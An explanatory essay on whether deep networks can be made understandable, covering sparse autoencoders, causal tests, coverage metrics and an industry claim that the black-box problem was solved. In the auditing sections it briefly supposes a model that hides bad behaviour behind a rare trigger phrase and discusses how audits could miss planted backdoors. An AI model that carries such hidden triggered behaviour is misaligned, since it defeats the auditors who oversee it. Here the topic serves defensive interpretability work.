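# Can interpretable-by-design models solve the black-box problem in deep learning, and how should a claim that it is solved be judged?

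## The black-box problem and the claims that it has been solved

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind chatbots, image recognition and most other recent advances in artificial intelligence. Its models are neural networks, which turn an input such as a sentence or a photograph into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. A computer, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers used in this arithmetic by repeatedly adjusting them until the outputs on a set of examples come close to the right ones. The finished model can be very accurate, but even its makers may be unable to explain why it gave one answer rather than another. Researchers call such a model a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but not the reasons for an output.

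The black-box problem matters in practice because a bank that refuses a loan may owe the applicant a reason, and an engineer has to find a fault before correcting it. In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, a 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball quotes a US Senate roadmap, which states that an opaque automated system "may be unacceptable" if a law requires people to know how it works. The study of what happens inside models is called interpretability, and the branch that takes trained networks apart to study their workings is called mechanistic interpretability. According to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, the conventional wisdom for decades was that taking networks apart in this way was impossible. He credits the researcher Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts.

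### How a network produces an answer

A network small enough to work through by hand shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a machine has two heat sensors, each of which reports 1 for hot and 0 for cool, and a warning light should come on when the two disagree. A neuron is a unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a number, called a weight, adds up the results (sometimes with a fixed offset) and, in the most common design, replaces a negative total with zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. Take two such neurons, A and B, and call the sensor readings x₁ and x₂:

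A = max(0, x₁ + x₂);  B = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1);  output = A − 2B

With one hot sensor, A is 1 and B is 0, so the output is 1 and the light comes on. With two hot sensors, A is 2 and B is 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0 and the light stays off. Neurons that work in parallel, as A and B do, form a layer. A deep network has many layers, and each takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs.

Training finds the weights by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Here the loss can be the squared error averaged over the four possible cases. Suppose training has found every weight except the last, which is −1 but should be −2. When both sensors are hot, the output is then 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0, and the loss is 1/4. Calculus shows which way to move the weight to reduce the loss. Moving it from −1 to −1.25 lowers the loss to about 0.14, and further steps bring it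 towards zero. Language models learn by the same procedure at an enormous scale. Their weights start out random, the model predicts the next word of a text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the prediction less wrong.

Nothing in this procedure favours weights that a person could understand. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that evolution and network training both produce intricate structure without any pressure to make it understandable.

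Nothing about the sensor network is hidden, and yet none of its seven numbers stands for "disagree". There is also more than one way to do the job. A second network could use the neurons C = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and D = max(0, x₂ − x₁), with C + D as the output. Both networks have a loss of exactly zero on the four training cases. Now let the sensors report half-warm as well, as 0.5:

| Sensor readings | A | B | Output of A and B network | Output of C and D network |
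|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the sensors agree, but the A and B network still turns the light on. The network adds the two readings, rather than comparing them, and turns the light on when the total is near 1. In training, this happened to coincide with the sensors disagreeing. "The light comes on when the sensors disagree" therefore correctly describes all of the network's behavior in training but is wrong about what causes it.

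Anyone can work this out by hand for seven numbers. A large language model has billions, and checking every case becomes impractical long before that, since thirty yes-or-no inputs already have more than a billion combinations. Knowing that each step is plain arithmetic doesn't help much. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against building superhuman AI, compares this to explaining a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds, in terms of quantum fields. The explanation would be true but useless to someone who wanted to know about the gears.

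Numbers alone don't make a system a black box either. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, was full of them, but *If Anyone Builds It* points out that its engineers could have explained exactly what each one meant, because they had put it there for a reason.

### Secrecy and complexity

People use "black box" for two different situations, which causes much confusion. In the first, someone keeps the model secret. A company may refuse to publish its model's weights or training data, or a lender may treat a ten-line scoring formula as a trade secret. The lender can see the grounds for its decision even though the applicant can't, so an order to disclose the formula would solve the problem.

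In the other situation, everything is open to inspection and people still cannot understand it. Meta, for instance, lets anyone download the weights of its Llama 3.1 models. A researcher with the smallest version on a laptop can read all eight billion weights, record every activation for any sentence, change one and run the model again. Ball stresses in Hyperdimensional that people can measure everything inside a neural network with perfect precision and still not understand it. Publishing the weights ends the secrecy, but outsiders can only then start to work out what the numbers do.

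### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards

The first of two broad ways to do that work is to make the model interpretable by design, which means building it so that the parts people read are the parts that compute the output. A scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts points for missed payments has this property. So does the C and D network above, on a small scale. Neuron C is active only when the first sensor is hotter than the second, neuron D is active only when the second is hotter than the first, and the output is just their sum. A model that displays a list of sensible-looking concepts next to its answer is not interpretable by design if it computes the answer some other way.

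The other way is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a finished model that a separate method produces. The method might rank the inputs by how much they seemed to matter, or fit a simple rule to the model's answers. Such accounts can be right, but a method given only the four training cases of the A and B network could well return "the sensors disagree", and that rule would match every output it was given.

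Mechanistic interpretability also works on finished models, but it looks for the actual mechanism rather than a rule that fits the outputs. Its first obstacle is polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation for them is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by having concepts share neurons. For example, suppose a network has four neurons and represents each concept by activating two of them. Four neurons make six pairs, so the network can store six concepts, and each neuron responds to three unrelated ones. This works as long as concepts seldom occur together. When two do, the code can become ambiguous. If all four neurons are active, the cause could be the pairs 1–2 and 3–4, or equally 1–3 and 2–4.

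To undo the overlap, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a few active features from a large list. For the four neurons, the ideal list would have six features, one for each concept. Researchers train the autoencoder to rebuild the original activations accurately while keeping most of the features inactive. This training doesn't name the features, so people or another AI model name them later by looking at which texts make each one active. A circuit is a small set of connected parts that carries out one identifiable computation. For example, neurons A and B and their weights form a circuit that detects a total near 1.

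A demonstration by the research lab Transluce in late 2024 shows these methods at their most persuasive. Many language models at the time answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce had collected statistics on what kinds of text most strongly activate the neurons of the small Llama 3.1 model, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When the researchers asked the model which number was bigger, it gave the usual wrong answer, and they looked up which neurons had been most active, especially on the word "bigger". Some of the most active neurons had descriptions that mentioned the September 11 attacks, dates in general or Bible verses. 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or a verse. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, the model answered correctly.

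Ablation means switching off a part to see what changes. Here it counts for more than the English labels, which can be plausible but irrelevant, because the corrected answer is evidence that the suppressed neurons contributed to the mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who saw the demonstration and describes it in *If Anyone Builds It*, applauded hard. He also observed that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program, and that knowing a little about what millions of neurons respond to is different from knowing everything about one of them.

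### Andreessen Horowitz tells two governments that the issue is resolved

A year before that demonstration, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told President Joe Biden that the black-box problem no longer existed. It made the claim in an open letter about the danger to open-source AI, responding to an executive order Biden had signed at the end of October 2023 that set out a plan for government testing of AI models. The letter was out by 3 November, when one of its signatories published a blog post, *Open Source AI*, urging people to read it (McNamara, 2023).

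The passage on black boxes is a single sentence. It states that advocates of AI safety guidelines often allude to the black-box nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this secures the integrity of open-source models. The firm later used the same sentence in written evidence to an inquiry into large language models by the UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Martin Casado (2023), a general partner at the firm, made the claim in slightly stronger words in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, addressed to a US Senate forum on AI risk on 6 December. He wrote that recent advances by the industry "have now solved this problem".

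The letter's well-known signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack, who runs a start-up that aims at artificial general intelligence, and the economist Tyler Cowen. The Press Herald also listed Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit and Tobi Lütke of Shopify. Several of them knew the technology well, so a government official without a background in machine learning would have had good reason to take the sentence seriously.

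The firm's only evidence was the phrase "recent advancements". It did not name a method, a model or a paper. Casado's statement to the Senate gives no better evidence, though he opens it by complaining that people who warn of AI catastrophe bring little or no data, and then calls for "factual, data-driven analysis".

The context of Casado's sentence helps explain it. He is defending open-source software, where thousands of people can read the code and find its flaws, and he mentions black boxes only as an objection to dismiss. But the comparison with code fails because programmers write source code, usually for reasons they can give, so a reader can often recognize a faulty line. The weights of an open model are produced by a training run. Letting thousands of people inspect them addresses secrecy, but it doesn't address the complexity that Casado needed to solve.

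The firm may have had sparse autoencoders in mind. These were the most promising development of the period, and a charitable reader could take "resolved" as an exaggeration of real progress. But a year later, progress still fell far short of the claim. Ball, who does not favor heavy regulation, reported in Hyperdimensional that researchers had by then extracted tens of millions of features from models such as Claude and GPT-4. He found this better than he would have guessed, but judged that it covered a small fraction of what a large network encodes.

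Interpretability researchers were blunter. *Lies and deception* (2024), by Garrison Lovely, quotes Nanda calling the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". Nanda added elsewhere that it was not "within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Leo Gao of OpenAI, who did early work on sparse autoencoders, said in 2024 that it is "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". In the weekly newsletter *AI #46*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote of the evidence to the Lords, "It seems you can just lie to the House of Lords."

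Carmack eventually called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue", and explained that he "hadn't proofread" the letter. Casado, when pressed, acknowledged that the statement was not true. Months later, Lovely noted that Casado still had it pinned to his Twitter timeline, and that neither he nor the firm had answered a request for comment. If Anyone Builds It reports that, to its writers' knowledge, nobody has corrected the record with either government. Both accounts come from opponents of the firm: Lovely was attacking its campaign against a Californian AI safety bill, and Yudkowsky has argued for years that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. But the central facts do not depend on trusting either account, because Casado's statement is on a US senator's website and the concessions are in the signatories' own words.

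Despite the episode, researchers do understand something about neural networks. Nanda himself told Wiblin that they are "only kind of a black box". Nobody has measured how far the field has come. *If Anyone Builds It* puts current understanding at less than one-thousandth of what Deep Blue's engineers had, but concedes in the next line that nobody calculated this.

Specialists have continued to treat the problem as unsolved. In September 2025, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) described the remaining work in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, whose many contributors include researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Nanda among them. Three months later, Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had stopped pursuing complete understanding in favour of work it could test against concrete safety goals on current models. That decision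 was about where effort would be most useful, and it leaves open whether complete understanding is possible.

### Three positions

Andreessen Horowitz's claim failed because nobody could say what it referred to. Others make more careful claims, but they disagree about where the solution lies or whether there is one.

Some argue that the black-box problem can be solved by building models whose workings are readable from the start. They think it was a mistake to train opaque models and then try to explain them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long made this case for simple models in high-stakes decisions. The makers of Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in layer of concepts, extend the idea to open-ended text.

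Others think that ordinary networks are already readable if one looks at them in the right way. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* takes this position. The 2023 letter made a crude version of the same claim, since it concerned existing models that nobody had built to be readable.

The remaining position is that some opacity is inherent. Ball argues for it in Hyperdimensional by comparing neural networks to markets and evolved organisms, which nobody designed and which arose through a search for whatever works. He borrows the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that even someone who knows the rules of some systems perfectly can find the result only by running them. If capable networks depend on such processes, forcing a network to be understandable would make it less powerful, and Ball thinks regulations that expect perfect explainability are unlikely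 to age well.

These positions conflict less than their advocates sometimes suggest, because they are often about different kinds of models. Someone can believe both that a readable model is good enough for loan decisions and that no fully readable model will ever be able to hold a conversation.

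## Turning the claim into statements that can be checked

"The black box is solved" is too vague to test, as Andreessen Horowitz's version was. A claim becomes testable when its maker fills in the blanks in a sentence like this:

> For *this model*, given *these inputs*, *these people* can answer *this question* with *this precision*, and better than they could with *this alternative*. The model's performance is lower by *this amount*.

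### Filling in the blanks

The claim should specify one exact version of the model, because retraining changes the weights and can change the grounds for an answer. It should also state which inputs it covers, because an explanation can be right for some inputs and wrong for others, as the half-warm readings showed for the A and B network.

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, argues that a system is opaque only to a particular person who lacks particular knowledge. His example is a program that scores loan applicants for risk. The bank teller who types in the data needs to know the right format for a date of birth. A colleague in the back office needs to know that a score of 0.794 means high risk. The applicant wants to know which factors counted against them, an examiner wants to know whether the program treats a foreign birthplace as a risk, and an engineer wants to know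 which internal variables to change. A bank could fully answer the teller's question without addressing the examiner's.

It also matters whether people want the reasons for one decision or the patterns in all of them, and how long they have to understand an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, contrast hospital bedside decisions, where staff must grasp one quickly, with scientific work, where a researcher may be willing to spend hours on it.

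Precision covers how exact the answers must be and how often they must be right. Naming the input that mattered most is much easier than predicting the model's score to two decimal places. A checkable claim also includes how much accuracy, if any, the maker gave up to make the model readable.

Makers most often leave the comparison blank. People who receive a model's answer with an explanation may do better only because of the answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies gave people explanations, and the meta-analysis found that these did not significantly improve the decisions. The right comparison is therefore usually with people who see only the model's answer.

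### What "transparent" can mean

Many model makers would fill in the question as "how does the model work?", which has at least three meanings. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes them.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can use its numbers to work through every step from input to output in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, number and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a branch of a decision tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution. Nobody can guarantee that training a deep network will work on a new problem.

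Lipton argues that a linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, though people often treat linear models as readable and neural networks as black boxes. At five seconds per multiplication, a person would need about 14 hours to work through 10,000 inputs for a single patient. Summarizing the most important inputs doesn't solve this. In an earlier KDnuggets blog post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, Lipton imagines a diabetes model that reports a high risk "because" of sugar intake and body mass, then asks what happens if the evidence is spread over a million inputs. If it were spread evenly, a ten-input summary would cover a hundred-thousandth of it.

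Even a short linear model can fail to be decomposable in the way its readers expect, because the meaning of a weight depends on the model's other inputs. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who sees only the positive weight might conclude that vaccines cause flu.

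A claim should specify whether a person can follow the whole model or just one prediction. In a decision tree with twenty levels, a person can follow the prediction for one patient through at most twenty questions, but the whole tree can have more than a million endpoints. Lipton concludes that no type of model is automatically interpretable, and that a very large linear model or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by his distinctions, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

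Even a person who can simulate a model may miss what matters about it if they try too few inputs.

### What each kind of test can support

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation by who takes part and what they do. At the most demanding level, experts do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation, and researchers count the errors. Fewer errors with the explanation would support a claim that it helps such doctors with such patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the model's explanation with those people write for one another, since it may help less than a colleague's note.

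A cheaper option is to have lay people do a simplified task. Researchers might show them an input and an explanation and ask them to predict the model's output, or to say what would have to change to get a different output. Good results support a claim that people can follow such explanations, perhaps under time pressure, but don't show that doctors will make better diagnoses. If the volunteers only choose which of two explanations they prefer, the evidence is weaker still, because people can prefer a false explanation.

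The easiest tests to run involve no people and use a formal proxy for how easy a model is to understand, such as its number of rules. These tests can show that one model has fewer rules than another. To conclude that the model with fewer rules is easier to understand, researchers need earlier evidence that people find models of this kind easier when they have fewer rules.

The claim therefore has to match the test. Doshi-Velez and Kim give one example, the claim that a decision tree with fewer than four levels helps US doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. This claim already specifies most of the details needed to check it. Only an experiment with doctors could confirm it, because counting the tree's branches would not show whether the tree helps them.

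Few explainability researchers test explanations on people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability, of which 128 (0.7%) reported a study with people. Many of the others may never have claimed to help anyone, so the neglect is probably less severe than this figure suggests. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. They found user studies in 11% of the papers and claims to test faithfulness in 56%.

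Claims about a network's internal parts are also sometimes stronger than the evidence supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If some of its activations predict when it will refuse, researchers can claim that refusal is readable from those activations. If changing the activations also changes how often the chatbot refuses, they can claim that the activations affect refusal under the conditions they tested. They still can't call those activations "the refusal mechanism", because other parts of the network might also produce refusals. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. They were judging wording, such as the verb "encodes", so the underlying results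 may well be sound.

### An applicant, a radiologist and an auditor

Seven criteria cover most of what people want from an explanation, or from a model that is supposed to need none. How much each one matters depends on the purpose:

| Criterion | Meaning | Refused loan applicant | Radiologist | Auditor looking for hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation describes what the model actually computes | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary |
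| Coverage | It accounts for enough of the model's behaviour | Main reasons for one refusal | Evidence that bears on the diagnosis | Rare cases as well as common ones |
| Human understanding | Its readers draw correct conclusions from it | Necessary, without any training | Necessary, and quickly | Necessary, but specialists can take weeks |
| Performance | The model still does its job well | Not needed for giving reasons | Necessary | Not needed, since a poor model can be audited too |
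| Generality | The account holds for new inputs | Not needed beyond this decision | Necessary for new patients and machines | Necessary, even for inputs meant to deceive |
| Stability | Competent analysts arrive at the same account | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| Usefulness | It improves a stated task | The applicant can correct or contest the decision | Diagnoses improve | The auditor finds the behaviour |

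Faithfulness is necessary in every column, but Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, stress that it is rarely enough. An applicant might learn, truthfully, that the bank would have approved the loan if they had been ten years younger, but they can't act on that. The researchers allow an exception for someone who only needs to know whether to rely on a particular output. A track record might serve that person better than an explanation of how the model works.

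The law already requires that explanations given to credit applicants be faithful. US Regulation B requires specific reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023). The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, took the position in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that lenders must still give specific reasons when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. In 2024, the CFPB noted that a list of the factors that lowered someone's credit score doesn't count as the reasons for refusing the loan. In a 2025 case about automated credit scoring, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must describe the procedure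 and principles it actually applied. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

Such an explanation can be narrow. "We recorded your income as £14,000" is enough if that was the reason, and the applicant can disprove it if it is wrong. Lipton argues that people can contest a decision only if the explanation contains falsifiable claims and there is some way to change the decision when one of them is wrong.

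A radiologist needs an explanation to add information beyond what is already visible. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a heat map that correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram. A heat map marks the regions of an image that most influenced a model. If the radiologist had already found the lesion, the map gives the radiologist no new information about the diagnosis or what to do next.

Guo and colleagues define usefulness precisely by specifying the possible actions, the possible states of the world and a value for each combination. In their example, a biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it is worth 0.5 either way. If the probability of disease is *p*, a biopsy has an expected value of 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*, so the doctor should order it when *p* is above 0.5. An explanation that moves the doctor's estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the decision,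 for better or worse, but one that moves it from 0.7 to 0.9 does not.

This allows a check before anyone sees an explanation. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimated that perfect use of the available information would raise the average value of these decisions by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter, over the best fixed policy. No explanation could add more than that. They also prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the X-ray and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from the two. Explanations therefore help only because people miss some of the information they already have, which is a strong reason to test explanations on people.

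The auditor has the hardest job. Suppose a model behaves well except when a request contains a certain phrase, which happens once in a million requests. An explanation that correctly accounts for 99.9% of requests could leave out every case the auditor is looking for. So besides high average coverage, the auditor needs to know what the unexplained requests could contain.

Auditors also need stable findings, because a finding is of little use if a second auditor would have reported the opposite. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using the task of completing a sentence with the correct name. He ran a standard circuit-finding tool with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and converted each resulting circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act. About half of the combinations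 produced a statement, and 73% of the pairs of statements disagreed. The most common statement placed the behaviour mainly in the network's early layers, and the second most common in the late layers.

Mahale proposes that such evidence is fit to file only if the most common statement makes up a large enough share of the results. The share was 41%, below his most lenient threshold of 80%. One small model and one task can't show how often this happens elsewhere, but they show that one careful analyst can get a clear answer that another would not.

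Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a stand-in task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out methods that would pass that task but fail the real one. This limits what an auditor can learn by skipping the questions above and testing only whether a method works, in the spirit of the pragmatic approach that Nanda's team adopted. For example, if researchers planted bad behaviour in some models to see whether a method finds it, a method that had only learned to recognise traces of the planting would find every planted case but might miss a real one.

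### The objection that nobody agrees on a definition

Researchers don't agree on what "interpretability" means, so setting criteria for it may seem pointless. Lipton wrote in 2016 that the word had no formal technical meaning and that claims about interpretability had a "quasi-scientific character". Ten years later, Moshkovitz and colleagues found that only 11% of the papers they surveyed gave a formal definition of what an explanation was meant to achieve.

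The disagreement over definitions matters less once a claim has a stated purpose. Doctors don't need an agreed definition of health to test whether a drug lowers blood pressure. In the later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton asked anyone who calls a model interpretable to settle on a specific definition first. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to state what they are explaining and to whom. They point to counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction. Anyone can check whether a proposed change alters the prediction and then look for a smaller one.

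Some researchers want a general mathematical definition. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) proposes one, but the definition applies only after someone has set the premises, and the paper leaves whatever depends on human judgement to user studies. For example, it treats the claim that a person can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs as one that user studies could refute.

If success is defined by purpose, the maker can choose an easy purpose. A lender could show that customers understand a list of the model's inputs and then advertise the model as "transparent". The best protection is to judge a claim by the purposes its audience would assume. Legislators who are told without qualification that the black-box problem is solved will reasonably assume that an auditor can now find hidden behaviour.

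Results are also hard to compare when studies have different purposes. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) suggests that laboratories use common terms to report details such as which parts of a network they studied, what they changed and what happened. It also suggests that they mark a result as "largely uncertain" if they could not follow the shared guidelines.

Sometimes the stated purpose makes it clear that no explanation is needed. Doshi-Velez and Kim cite sorting post by postal code and preventing aircraft collisions, where either errors have minor consequences or long experience has shown that the system works. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) makes the same point about a network that imitates a slow physics simulation. Scientists can check the network's predictions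 against the simulation, so they have little need to understand its inner workings.

### A worked example

Suppose a company announces that "our chest X-ray network is no longer a black box". The network gives each X-ray a pneumonia score and issues a warning if the score is high enough. The new version also lists up to three findings beside each warning, such as a cloudy patch in the lower left lung, and the company maintains that these findings produced the warning. It could fill in the blanks as follows:

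| Blank | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 3.2, with its weights and warning threshold frozen |
| Inputs | Frontal X-rays of adults at four named hospitals, one of which supplied no training images |
| Question | Which findings produced this warning? |
| People | Practising radiologists with no training in machine learning, given 30 seconds |
| Precision | For at least 90% of all warnings, removing the listed findings from the computation cancels the warning, and removing the same number of other findings does not |
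| Cost | At most one percentage point fewer pneumonia cases detected than by the company's best opaque network, with no more false alarms |
| Comparison | Radiologists who see the X-ray and the warning but no findings |

The words "all warnings" refer to coverage, the share of warnings for which the network lists findings. If it listed findings for only 60% of warnings and those lists were right 95% of the time, the company could advertise 95%, but the network would have correctly explained only 57% of all warnings. Losing one percentage point of sensitivity would mean ten more missed cases among every thousand people with pneumonia, which a hospital might reasonably refuse to accept.

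The remaining criteria need pass marks too. For human understanding, radiologists who have seen the findings should correctly predict, for 80% of new images, whether the model would still give the warning without a given finding. For stability, two teams who follow the same written procedure should name the same main finding for 90% of warnings. For usefulness, radiologists who see the findings should reject at least ten percentage points more of the false warnings than the comparison group, and at most one percentage point more of the correct warnings. For generality, the results from each hospital have to meet the pass marks separately.

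All these numbers are invented, and a real company would have to justify its own by the harm that errors cause. More importantly, it should write them down, with a date, before anyone sees the results. Mahale did this in his study of circuits and also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome, so that he could not present either as a surprise.

Suppose the lists of findings pass the precision test for 96% of warnings at each of three hospitals, but for only 74% at the hospital that supplied no training images. With equal numbers of warnings, the average is 90.5%, which is above the pass mark, but the claim still fails because each hospital had to pass separately. If the company dropped the fourth hospital and announced a success at the other three, it would be choosing its inputs after seeing the results. It can make the narrower claim about those three hospitals if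 it tests that claim on new images.

The radiologists might also reject no more false warnings with the findings than without them. In that case the company could still say, for the three hospitals and after the new test, that its lists correctly identify what produced the warnings, but not that they help radiologists. Even if the network passed every test, the result would apply only to warnings. Why the network missed a case of pneumonia would be a different question, for which the company would have to fill in the blanks again.

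## Tests for whether an explanation is true, complete and useful

Once a claim is specific enough to check, the first test should be whether the parts an explanation names affect the model's output. If they don't, there is little point in measuring how much of the model they account for or whom the explanation helps.

### Changing the named part

In a causal test, the judge writes down what should happen if a named part changes, then changes it and compares the result with the prediction. The simplest change is ablation, which switches the part off. For example, someone might claim that neuron B in the warning-light network keeps the light off when both sensors are hot. Without B, the light should then wrongly come on for two hot sensors and otherwise work as before. Setting B to zero leaves neuron A as the output, which is 2 for two hot sensors, 1 for either one alone and 0 for none, so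 the prediction is right in all four cases.

An explanation can be measured by the share of its predictions that come true, compared with a control. For example, Transluce repaired the 9.11 mistake by suppressing the September 11 neurons. The repair is much stronger evidence that those neurons contributed to the mistake if suppressing the same number of other active neurons does not fix it.

The result also depends on what replaces the missing activation. The part may rarely take the value zero, so researchers often use its average instead. Over the four cases, A averages 1. If zero replaces A, the light never comes on, which suggests that A turns it on. If 1 replaces A, the light comes on even when both sensors are cool, which suggests that A keeps it off. Both results are correct, and a report that gave only one would mislead.

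A stricter version copies an activation from one run into another. The judge shows the network two hot sensors, records that B is 1, and inserts that value while the network is processing a single hot sensor. If B means "both sensors are hot", the light should turn off, and it does, because the output falls from 1 to −1. The score is the share of such swaps that turn out as the explanation predicts. A large network allows too many swaps to try them all, so researchers usually test a random sample (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*).

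Causal tests can miss parts that matter or give weight to parts that are normally idle. If two parts do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, so testing them one at a time will suggest that neither matters. Inserting an activation can also put the network into a state it never reaches by itself and activate a pathway that is normally idle. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute over these "dormant pathways". Critics of one method warned that the pathways could make an explanation misrepresent the mechanism, and its defenders replied that the explanation still let people predict and control the output. That reply should satisfy someone who wants to steer the model, but an auditor needs to know what the model does without intervention.

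A model that is interpretable by design should pass a causal test by definition. But *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of such designs by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), includes models with a side channel that carries some information around the readable parts. Editing a concept in such a model can visibly change the output even if the output depends mostly on the side channel. Gao, Meng and colleagues also note that evidence from single interventions is hard to combine into an account of the whole model, so coverage needs a separate test.

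### Replacing the model with its explained part

To test coverage, the judge removes whatever the explanation leaves out and measures how much worse the model becomes. With a circuit, this means ablating the rest of the network. With a sparse autoencoder, the judge swaps the model's activations at some layer for the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and lets the model carry on from there. The usual measure is "loss recovered":

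loss recovered = 1 − (loss with replacement − loss of full model) / (loss with part removed − loss of full model)

Suppose the full model has a loss of 2.0. Deleting the layer's activations raises the loss to 8.0, and using the reconstruction in their place brings it down to 2.3. The loss recovered is 1 − 0.3/6.0, or 95%.

The score is nearly perfect largely because the loss after deletion is 8.0. Deleting everything at one layer damages a language model so badly that almost any replacement looks good by comparison. If a gentler removal, such as substituting average activations, raised the loss only to 4.0, the same reconstruction would score 85%.

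A better yardstick is how much training the lost performance represents. A language model's loss falls along a fairly regular curve as its developers spend more computing power, or compute, on training. Suppose the curve for this kind of model is

L = 1.7 + 0.3 × (C/C₀)^−0.15

where C is the compute and C₀ is the amount that went into the full model. At C = C₀ the loss is 2.0, as it should be. To find the compute that gives a loss of 2.3, subtract 1.7 and divide by 0.3, which leaves (C/C₀)^−0.15 = 2. So C/C₀ = 2^(−1/0.15), or about 0.01. The model with "95% of its loss recovered" performs like one trained with about a hundredth of the compute. Much of what the other 99% bought is missing from the explanation.

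The numbers in this example are invented, but real ones have looked similar. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq estimated on the forum LessWrong (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) that inserting a leading sparse autoencoder at one layer usually cut a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. The best result he knew of was a tenth, for an autoencoder with 16 million features that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites the same figure. Reading a circuit made of features would require autoencoders at several layers at once, which Bushnaq expected to reduce performance further.

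One weakness of the conversion is that it depends on the curve. With an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.15, the same loss of 2.3 corresponds to a tenth of the compute. A commenter on Bushnaq's post objected that the right curve is typically hard to find, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful despite the damage. A maker should therefore publish the three raw losses so that others can convert them with a curve they trust.

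A perfect coverage score is also easy to get. Bushnaq points out that using the network's own neurons as the explanation gives perfect reconstruction. Such an explanation is complete, but it doesn't make the network any easier to understand.

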